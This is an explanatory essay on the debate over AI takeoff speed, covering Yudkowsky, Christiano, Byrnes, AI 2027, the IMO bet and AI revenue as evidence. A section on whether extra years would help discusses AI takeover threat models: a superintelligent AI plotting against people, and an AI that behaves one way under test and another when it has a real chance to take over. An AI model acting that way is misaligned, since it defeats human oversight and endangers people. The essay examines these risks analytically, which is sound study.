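A few people changed their minds. Yudkowsky has confirmed that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He hasn't withdrawn his view of how much room there is above Einstein, where most of a FOOM would happen. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by his own test, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

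Measuring from a similar starting point removes only part of the difference between the 2008 and 2025 claims. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives four months after the superhuman AI researcher, and in the median forecast it arrives nine months after. A superhuman AI researcher isn't quite AGI, but four to nine months is a fairer comparison with "weeks or hours" than a year is, and it is still several times longer.

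### What the claims have in common

Most versions of the fast takeoff claim predict that AI will speed up AI research, and that the results will come faster than institutions can respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the world will face major decisions "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Christiano largely agrees, writing that AI will probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable, with a real chance that it takes months. He added that this speed makes AI harder to align with what people want.

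This is a substantial prediction, and many people reject it. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about extinction expect automated science to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down. She calls this a belief in no takeoff at all.

But "faster than institutions can respond" covers very different situations. Nobody can do anything about a takeoff that lasts a few hours. If it lasts a year, a government that already has the legal power to stop a training run could do so, although it probably couldn't create and staff a new regulator in time.

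The old and new claims also differ on what is improving. In 2008, Yudkowsky described one AI rewriting its own code. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company in October 2027 has 330,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Together they do about 1.6 million person-years of work in a month. Both takeoffs are local, meaning that one project gets ahead of the rest of the world. But the company depends on electricity, enormous data centers and a large staff, which a government could find and interfere with.

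The old and new claims also differ on where the speed comes from. In Bostrom's equation, the rate of improvement is effort divided by difficulty. As Byrnes points out, forecasters who focus on current AI expect difficulty to be high and to rise steeply, but effort to rise even more. People who expect a late insight think difficulty will be low once someone has had the right idea. Improvement becomes ten times as fast if effort rises a hundredfold and difficulty tenfold, or if effort stays the same and difficulty falls to a tenth. Restricting the supply of chips would slow improvement a lot if rising effort is the cause, but not much if the problem has become easy.

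The claims also differ over whether people will see the takeoff coming. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* shows why steady progress might not give much warning. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The rate of progress was the same in both years, though nobody could have known that without the right measure.

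### Does the old fast phase survive inside the new period?

Cotra thinks the fast phase described in the old claims could come at the end of a longer takeoff. She measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year will then bring.

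In the fast takeoff she describes, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself for some months until it is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology hardly changes during that time. The AI then needs only "months or weeks or days" to create technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

AI progress also accelerates in the slow takeoff, but only once AI and robots have automated the physical side of AI production, including chipmaking. People see signs of this in the physical world before AI can do all of science, and the world becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra starts both scenarios in 2028 to make them easier to compare, though she thinks a slower takeoff would probably start later.

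The fast version would surprise people outside AI companies more than people inside them. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's cognitive ability would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. She chose physical technology instead because it better represents what outsiders would experience. In the invented example, a company's employees could watch their AI improve for three years while the output figures stayed normal.

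Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Cotra describes a short final phase and uses nanotechnology as an example. But Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" was the time an AI would take to become superintelligent. In Cotra's fast takeoff, that takes months, and the AI might then need "days" to develop new technology.

The AI 2027 forecast ends with something closer to the original claim of takeoff within days. At its final multiplier of 2,000, one week would bring 38 years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Yudkowsky's description could mostly fit that last week, although the whole takeoff lasts about a year. However, the multiplier is largely a guess and applies only to software.

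The case for a takeoff in days is weaker for physical technology than for software. Cotra describes a view but doesn't calculate how fast progress would be under it. Better algorithms let a company run more AI experiments on the same chips, but they don't make a battery age faster. AI could replace some physical tests with simulations or choose tests far better, but nobody knows how much time that would save.

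The answer matters a great deal for military power. A project that is six months ahead has a lead of two centuries if technology advances 400 years in each calendar year, but only two years if it advances four. This is why Cotra thinks disagreements about takeoff speed lie behind most disagreements about how dangerous AI is. She also thinks slowing down would be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrived.

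### Did the old view need a final insight?

Kokotajlo argued with another LessWrong user about what the old claim had been. The other user had read the older arguments for a modeling project. In that user's summary, a team discovers the last piece of "deep math" needed for AGI and combines it with what the field already knows, and the resulting AGI quickly becomes more capable and takes over the world.

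Kokotajlo's own scenarios didn't require such a discovery, because the ideas, data and computing power for AGI might already exist and investors might have missed the chance to combine them on a large scale. The first project to try would then have a lead, and even an ordinary lead might be enough. The other user thought this was a different theory from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, since the project wins because its rivals are late rather than because it has solved a hard final problem.

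Kokotajlo replied that he had always taken his version to be the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered most likely. He thought they had mentioned a last discovery only to show how fast a takeoff could be. He agreed that Yudkowsky had once expected progress to depend more on insights and less on making models bigger, but said that Yudkowsky had changed his mind long ago. The other user wasn't convinced, because Yudkowsky had publicly disowned other old writings but, as far as this user knew, had never revised what he had written about takeoff.

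The other user then reread the relevant chapters of *Superintelligence* and found support for both readings. Bostrom compares the delays between rival projects, much as Kokotajlo did, but he also describes an AI that passes straight through the human range once one missing insight is found. He suggests that a small team might make the last breakthrough if the design depends on a few basic principles, but is less likely to if the system has many parts to tune. Bostrom never says which future he considers typical. Kokotajlo wished he had, but thought the incentives discouraged it, because people blame forecasters for wrong predictions and praise them for vague ones.

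In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky seems to have preferred a late insight as the explanation for a fast takeoff, without making it a necessary part of the claim. He considered it less likely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, but *Hard Takeoff* also includes an AI that speeds itself up by acquiring more computers, which requires no new mathematics from its programmers. AI 2027 would be a rival theory if the claim required a late insight, but without that requirement it can count as a slower version of the same theory.

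### Byrnes's defense of the older claim

Byrnes thinks most of the old picture is still right. He doesn't expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, ever to reach superintelligence, but he expects researchers to find a different kind of AI with what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, which he believes is mostly one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet that design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

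He expects this new kind of AI to need very little computing power or research. Training it to human level might take a couple of weeks on something like one consumer graphics card. It might take 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn an AI that looks irrelevant into a superintelligence. The automated researchers in AI 2027 do that much work in under a minute by October 2027.

Byrnes estimates that the rise would take at most about two years, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could complete it within a week. His upper estimate is longer than the AI 2027 takeoff, but he starts counting from an AI that nobody takes seriously, which is far less capable than the superhuman coder AI 2027 starts from.

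Byrnes argues that language models learn mainly by imitating human text. This makes them useful early but limits how far they can go, because the text contains only what people already know. An AI that learns more like a brain would have to work out almost everything for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going far beyond that level takes very little more, so most of the difficulty would come before the AI impressed anyone.

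Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Byrnes expects a fast takeoff that comes as a surprise. Yudkowsky's main mechanism was recursive self-improvement, which Byrnes thinks could shorten the takeoff but isn't necessary for it. He believes an AI that was excellent at AI research would already be superhuman at nearly everything else, so the most important part of the takeoff would be over. AI 2027 keeps recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, but its takeoff is longer and comes with more warning.

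One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that a new kind of AI would also appear in a weaker form first. Developers might combine it with language models, so its effects would blend into existing trends, and the commenter expected it to still take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range. Byrnes answers that this would require some obstacle that lets the AI do impressive things but prevents superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

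Another reader gave about a 3% chance to a strict version of the old story, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. The estimate assumes that no larger group gets there first and that nobody is deliberately holding AI back. Byrnes's claim allows up to two years, so the 3% estimate doesn't apply to it.

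The human brain is good evidence that an efficient general learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how people will discover one, since they might find it in pieces and use each piece. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, though he lists a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also acknowledges that his figures for research time are guesses.

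### MIRI's position in 2025

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky helped found, no longer gives a figure for the length of the takeoff in its main public summary. That summary, *The Problem* (August 2025), predicts that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result" in superintelligence. It mentions a feedback loop of self-improvement and argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. These claims would be compatible with a takeoff of three days or, arguably, three years. The blog Bayesian Investor responds that the prediction seems true for weak meanings of "likely" or "quickly".

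Part of MIRI's evidence comes from the game of Go. MIRI says AI went in about a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, readers quoted a stronger claim, that AI vastly outperforms people as soon as it can do something at all, or very soon afterward. One reader asked for a citation and said this seemed false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things.

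A more sympathetic participant admitted that the sentence was an exaggeration. He thought Go programs had taken about eight years to go from playing reasonably well to being vastly superhuman, and chess programs about forty. He suggested a weaker claim, that people usually can no longer compete "just a handful of years" after AI becomes competitive with professionals. His figure for Go is longer than MIRI's one year because he starts counting from a much lower level of play than the weakest professional's, where MIRI starts.

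### Would a few extra years help?

A critic in the discussion of *The Problem* argued that the weaker claim makes MIRI's case much more complicated. If AI roughly as good as people at broad skills exists for several years before superintelligence, the danger will be more obvious. Researchers could also study how such systems misbehave, use them for safety research and have them guard against more powerful AI. One participant thought a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another expected AI to be very helpful for safety work for a shorter period, though for more than six to twelve months.

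Yudkowsky replied that a slower rise in AI capabilities doesn't remove the main problem. People can learn from AI while it is too weak to take over, but at some point they have to rely on those lessons with an AI that could take over if the lessons are wrong. This is true whether the rise takes a day or a decade. He expected many things to change between the weaker AI and the stronger one, and thought people would foresee only some of them.

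Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that this transition is risky but disputed that it will probably fail. An AI might start plotting against people long before it is capable enough to succeed, which would give researchers a chance to catch it and test remedies. Or it might start only after it is already much better than people at everything, in which case researchers could get its help before then. Either way, a gradual rise in ability gives researchers time to learn. If the whole rise takes a few days, an AI is likely to become able to plot and able to succeed at almost the same time.

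Another participant pointed out that a superintelligent AI, unlike most machines that engineers test in advance, would know whether it had a real opportunity to take over. He compared it to a satellite with one program for tests and another for launch, whose engineers can test only the first. Shlegeris answered that researchers could still practice with weaker AI, which would be easier to fool.

Shlegeris understood Yudkowsky to believe that people would fail even with a ten-year pause in which they could use AGI for research. Another participant thought this overstated Yudkowsky's view, and that Yudkowsky would see noticeably better odds with such a pause but still bet on humanity losing. A third participant agreed that ten years would be better than three, but thought it unwise to be satisfied with either, because the stakes would justify spending a thousand years on the problem.

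Byrnes is pessimistic for a reason that doesn't depend on the dragon argument. He expects that once the new kind of AI he describes is good enough to contribute to alignment research, it could also invent superintelligence very easily, while alignment will still require difficult conceptual work. Any period in which the AI could help with alignment would then be too short to matter.

Extra years can't guarantee safety because, as Yudkowsky argues, people must eventually trust an AI they couldn't stop. But experience with weaker AI could still make success more likely. How much it helps depends on whether methods that work on weaker AI keep working on stronger systems, which researchers don't yet know. In an interview summarized by Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, says he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.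 He thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

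## Whether the record so far shows who was right

Most of the claims in this debate concern a period that hasn't started. No AI system can yet do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, so nobody can time the rise from that level to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" and Bostrom's three classes are therefore untested. Christiano's test can't give a result until world output doubles within a year. As of October 2026, the superhuman coder that starts the takeoff in AI 2027 is still five months away, even by the scenario's own calendar.

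The same people also said or implied things about the years before takeoff, and events can test those:

- Hanson expected software copies of human brains to be the first machines with human-level ability.
- Yudkowsky expected AI to pass quickly from the level of a stupid person to that of a genius.
- Christiano expected AI to earn a great deal of money before it transformed the economy.
- The AI Futures Project made detailed predictions for 2025, and measurable progress went at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

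Hanson has been wrong about the route so far. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed a lot faster than brain uploading, and Alexander thought this probably made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008. Yudkowsky has claimed that events have supported his side of their debate more than Hanson's. But Hanson's main point was that no single project was likely to get far ahead of the rest, and the AI Futures Project put the leading American company only zero to two months ahead in 2025. Hanson would have expected such a small lead, although Yudkowsky's prediction was about the leader's position during a takeoff, not before one.

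Yudkowsky also gave a reason why the near-term record might do little to settle his dispute with Christiano. He thought both of them were likely to predict the next few years by extending straight trend lines for as long as they could. If so, a few years of steady progress would be what both expected.

### What AI earns before takeoff

In 2023, Christiano proposed a way to get evidence from those years anyway. He described the dispute as being about how much AI would affect the economy before it was powerful enough to double output every year. On the slow view, general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, and automating the rest of the economy would look like a continuation of the trend. On the fast view, they would be earning less, but it's unclear how much less. He suggested anything from $10 million, for "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion.

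Suppose a believer in fast takeoff spreads the probability of takeoff evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. The range covers six powers of ten, so each gets one sixth of the probability. Revenue of $1 billion is two powers of ten into the range, so the believer gave a 2/3 chance of reaching it without a takeoff. A believer in slow takeoff thought this was practically certain. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff therefore favors slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 3/2. If there is still no takeoff at $100 billion, four powers of ten into the range, the factor is 3.

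Christiano guessed that general AI systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023 and were on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. Revenue grew much faster than that. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annual run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Together the two figures come to about $135 billion. Both are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They also project recent sales over a whole year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months.

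| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Factor favoring slow takeoff, $10 trillion ceiling | Factor with a $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
| $135 billion (the reported run rates) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |

The last column is there because Christiano later offered to raise the upper end of the range to $100 trillion, to be more generous to the fast view.

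A factor of 3.2 is evidence for slow takeoff, but it wouldn't change many people's minds. Someone who began 90% confident in a fast takeoff would still be about 74% confident. The factor also depends on where the range begins. If it was obvious all along that AI would earn at least $1 billion, the range should start there, and the reported run rates then favor slow takeoff by a factor of only about 2.1, or 1.7 with the higher ceiling.

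Christiano himself thought the technology of 2023 could easily earn $10–100 billion a year with no further progress. Anyone who agreed with him then should have expected most of the revenue growth that followed, whatever they thought about takeoff. The revenue is therefore stronger evidence against people who doubted in 2015 that AI would be useful before it became overwhelmingly powerful than against people who still expected a fast takeoff in 2023.

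The speed of the growth is also some evidence against Christiano. Revenue rose from $1 billion to $135 billion in about three years, or roughly fivefold a year. In Christiano's simple model of AI as a substitute for human labor, takeoff is fast by his own test if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. Revenue is a poor stand-in for output, and growth may slow, but at this rate AI revenue would pass $10 trillion in less than three years, and most of the economy would hardly have changed until near the end of that period. The same figures can therefore support Christiano's view of how much AI earns before takeoff while undermining his view of the order in which output doubles.

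Some fast-takeoff supporters might object that no revenue figure could help their side. Christiano accepted this but didn't see it as a flaw in the test. If Alice thinks the world will end on a fixed date and Bob thinks it could end at any moment before then, every uneventful day makes Bob's view less likely. Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky, in particular, hadn't acknowledged the evidence.

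### Does a fast takeoff predict anything about chatbots?

The main reply apparently came from Byrnes, since another participant calls the writer Steven and the views match those in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expected less than two years between people widely understanding how AGI algorithms could work and the singularity, and said he didn't know whether that counted as "fast". He didn't regard large language models as early AGI, so he thought Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make, and that a belief in fast takeoff was no more relevant to that question than a belief in plate tectonics.

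Byrnes compared it with the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't tell us how long tritium takes to decay. It would be a mistake to treat the law as predicting that every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe is equally likely, and then to give it a low score when someone measures the half-life. Byrnes did have expectations about AI revenue, but he based them on markets and on what the systems could do.

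Christiano answered that this works for a claim about AGI but not for one about takeoff. If other AI transforms the world before AGI exists, takeoff was slow, whatever happens after AGI arrives. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting that lesser systems won't transform the world first. He made an exception for people who expect AGI very soon, who can say that lesser systems won't have time to have a large effect.

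Byrnes conceded the point and said he expected language models to fall short of transforming the world, at least on the scale of the industrial revolution, though they might still matter as much as the internet. He thought AI could reach that level and then plateau without producing small failures that resembled later catastrophes, and without changing what people should do now about AGI. Those were his reasons for caring whether takeoff was slow, so a large but bounded AI industry wouldn't have changed his plans.

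Christiano then asked where revenue would plateau, and what principle would allow $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. Without such a principle, he thought, Byrnes should spread his expectations over many possible limits and lose some confidence each time revenue passed one.

Byrnes considered the low limits silly from the start. The translation industry was supposedly worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI short of AGI could never earn $1 billion. He thought Christiano's theory made an obvious prediction (more than $1 billion) and a controversial one (more than $100 trillion), and that confirming the obvious one should impress nobody. He thought people who hadn't expected language models to do so much, himself included, had to change their minds to some extent, but because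 of what the models could do. In his view, the revenue figure added little to that evidence.

Christiano is right that a takeoff forecast has consequences for the systems that come first, but Byrnes is right that the probabilities Christiano assigned to the fast view weren't anybody's actual forecast. Byrnes also made a forecast that events can test. He mostly expected language models to level off at a point where they assist capable people instead of replacing them, though he said he could be totally wrong. If language models begin to run research projects without people, his forecast will have failed, even if the new kind of AI he expects also arrives later.

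### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that could be settled before a takeoff, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which top high-school students work on six problems over two days. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano had given this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

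Instead of money, Christiano offered Yudkowsky one "bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had given that outcome a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, and each doubling counts as one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano at first wrote that observers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won. A commenter thought this was far too strong because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

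In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI gave an experimental language model the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI said that the model used only general-purpose techniques.

Even these terms left some confusion about what would count. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that the biggest source of confusion was whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year, because both men had used the looser wording early on. A company that waited a long time to announce a result might have adjusted its system after seeing the problems. A reader of Christiano's post later reported that the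 market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

Yudkowsky won the bet, but its terms don't define when a takeoff starts or ends. The gold medal shows that AI became good at one kind of mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, which is evidence about timelines. Superintelligence could still arrive a week after a 2025 gold medal or thirty years after it.

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because an early gold would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on gradually building bigger models. But he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded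 fields, since investment in theorem proving had been low, or whether extrapolating trends works, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

A medal is also a noisy measure of mathematical ability. A former contestant who had helped judge a harder competition pointed out that a program could probably solve most geometry problems by brute algebra. He estimated that a specialized system in 2015 might have scored 35 of the 42 points without being close to solving the hardest problem. His argument was a reason to give gold a higher probability than Christiano did, but it's less relevant to the actual result if OpenAI's description of its model is accurate.

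Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% multiplies its odds by 7/3. Revenue of $100 billion favors slow takeoff by the same factor, given the $100 trillion ceiling. Someone who accepted both of Christiano's tests as stated, and treated "hard" and "fast" as the same thing, would end up with the same odds they started with.

### The bet they didn't make

Yudkowsky wrote that he and Christiano settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several other events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view of the future than under his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had already faced the danger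 from AI.

In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of more than 10% economic growth before 2045, provided that he and Yudkowsky both felt automation was the cause and not, say, recovery from a pandemic. This would test his view much more directly than a mathematics contest. But it wouldn't settle the matter by his own definition, because four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, and a slow takeoff requires it to double.

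The bet was also awkward to settle, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano therefore proposed to concede once there clearly wasn't time for four years of fast growth, for example if output rose by 50% in one year after rising by less than 10% the year before. He admitted it was unsatisfying to pay out right before the end. Any bet on the length of a fast takeoff has the same difficulty, which may be one reason the public record contains a bet about school mathematics instead.

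### The village idiot and Einstein

In 2008, Yudkowsky illustrated the range of possible minds with a line that put a village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other, far above a chimpanzee and with plenty of room above them. In 2025, a social media user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that this chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. The bet was apparently the one on the Olympiad. He thought AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

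In a LessWrong post, Shlegeris said he had long considered the chart the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues were "super wrong", and that they had never publicly reckoned with it. A reader objected that the chart was about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, which nothing since 2008 had tested. Shlegeris agreed and concluded that he had been sloppy to read it as a claim about how long AI would take to move between the levels it showed.

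Yudkowsky then told him he didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and hadn't been talking about the levels above that. He dates AI's arrival at the lower level to 2024, about two years ago, so getting to the higher one has already taken far longer than weeks, whether or not AI has completed it.

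One participant thought it was too soon to call this a big mistake. He wrote that many people were still saying at the end of 2024 that language models couldn't reason at all, and that eight months later two models had reached gold-medal level. He thought the chart would have held up very well if AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years.

Another participant answered by quoting the "weeks or hours" of 2008 and Alexander's example of a takeoff in a month. A few years was much slower than that, and this participant thought newcomers didn't realize how fast a takeoff people had been talking about. Someone who had worked at MIRI remembered the claim the same way, having understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would take days, weeks or months to go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. He thought many of the predictions people around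 MIRI made at the time depended on this stronger claim, and he wished everyone had been clearer about it.

These recollections go further than the 2008 wording, which doesn't specify how capable the AI is when the takeoff begins. They are still good evidence of what people close to Yudkowsky understood, and it would be odd if so many of them had misremembered the short timescale.

A similar argument took place around the time of o1's release. One side said the old claim was about what happens once AI improves itself mostly without human involvement. They said there was hardly any evidence about this because it hadn't happened yet, and that the claim had never ruled out useful AI beforehand. The other side agreed that nobody had explicitly ruled it out, but argued that Yudkowsky and his allies had at least implicitly pictured less AI in the world before self-improvement, because otherwise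 they would have spent less time talking past Christiano.

### Has takeoff started?

The reader who had corrected Shlegeris also doubted that the past eight years had tested anything about takeoff speed. World output hadn't doubled within four years, let alone one, and AI hadn't discernibly affected it. By Christiano's definition, takeoff hadn't begun, so nobody could have observed that it was slow.

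Someone else replied that takeoff had begun, because AI short of AGI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The skeptic said that Christiano had expected crazy things to be happening before powerful AI arrived, and in 2025 they weren't. So anyone who thought takeoff was under way, or who expected superintelligence as soon as *AI 2027* did, was predicting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

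Steady progress fits Christiano's view, but very short timelines don't, which is a good argument against people who cite the two together as a victory for him.

The participants also disagreed about why AI was passing through the human range so slowly. One suggested that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. Knowledge raises performance more gradually than intelligence does, so models improve more slowly than people expected in the 2010s. As evidence, this participant noted that a person learns far more from a thousand games of chess than an AI does. A critic answered that developers hadn't tried hard to make game-playing AI learn from few games, because it can easily play more games against itself. Game-playing networks are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than the brain, and smaller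 networks need more data.

A different explanation, similar to Byrnes's argument about imitation, was that training on human text takes a model to a roughly human level within months, but each later improvement needs new research. Another participant objected that measures such as the length of task AI can complete had risen at least as steeply after GPT-4 as before it, with no sign of a slowdown at the human level. A third thought the two agreed about the growth rate but were judging its suddenness over different spans of time.

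Another participant reread part of the 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano and thought Christiano looked mildly better, because he had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability. But Christiano seemed to have been wrong about Nvidia, and Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet. The comparison was also difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

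### Which predictions a new definition can rescue

Yudkowsky underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, and he has said so. He could have defended his estimate by insisting that his chart was only about how much room there is above Einstein, as Shlegeris was ready to believe, or that language models only appear to be at the village idiot's level. Some of his defenders still make the second argument. They may be right that today's AI works differently from a human mind, but then they need to say what would count as a real village idiot before the next system arrives. Otherwise, they could dismiss any slow passage through the human range by saying that the AI wasn't really at the village idiot's level.

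Yudkowsky's prediction of "weeks or hours" is still open, but a looser use of "fast takeoff" could hide its failure. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a year, people will say that the fast-takeoff side was right, even though it will have been wrong about the speed by the definition Yudkowsky gave in 2008. He also allowed in that debate for a rise that took two years, so he could fairly claim that his argument for a local takeoff had survived, but not his timescale.

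The stronger claim that the former MIRI worker remembered, in which AI goes from almost useless to overpowering within months, is already false of language models, which have been doing paid intellectual work for years. Byrnes keeps a version of the claim by measuring takeoff from the arrival of a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. He said in 2023 that he didn't count language models as early AGI and predicted that they would plateau, so he isn't evading the evidence. But most of what happens with language models can't count against his takeoff forecast. People who once expected AI in general to advance this abruptly, and who adopt his distinction only now, are replacing a failed prediction with a new one.

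Christiano was right that AI would become a large business before it transformed the economy, and it's hard to see a definition that would make him wrong about this. But revenue of $135 billion is still barely more than 1% of $10 trillion, so most of his prediction remains untested. His prediction about world output also leaves him more leeway than its precise wording suggests. He expected takeoff to look fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, so anyone who picks the measure afterward may be deciding who was right. If official output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years, the prediction he published in 2018 will have failed, even if AI improved smoothly throughout.

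His Olympiad forecast counts against him under any definition of fast takeoff, because he fixed the contest, the years and the probability beforehand. But he gave the event a probability of 8%, and about one in twelve events that a good forecaster rates at 8% should happen.

The AI Futures Project has changed its starting point from the superhuman coder to the automated coder, which is easier to build. It made the change openly and gave its reasons, but the change could cause confusion in 2027. If a company announces that AI has replaced its programmers, that will satisfy the newer definition, but anyone grading the original scenario will also have to check whether the AI meets the superhuman coder's requirements for speed and number of copies.
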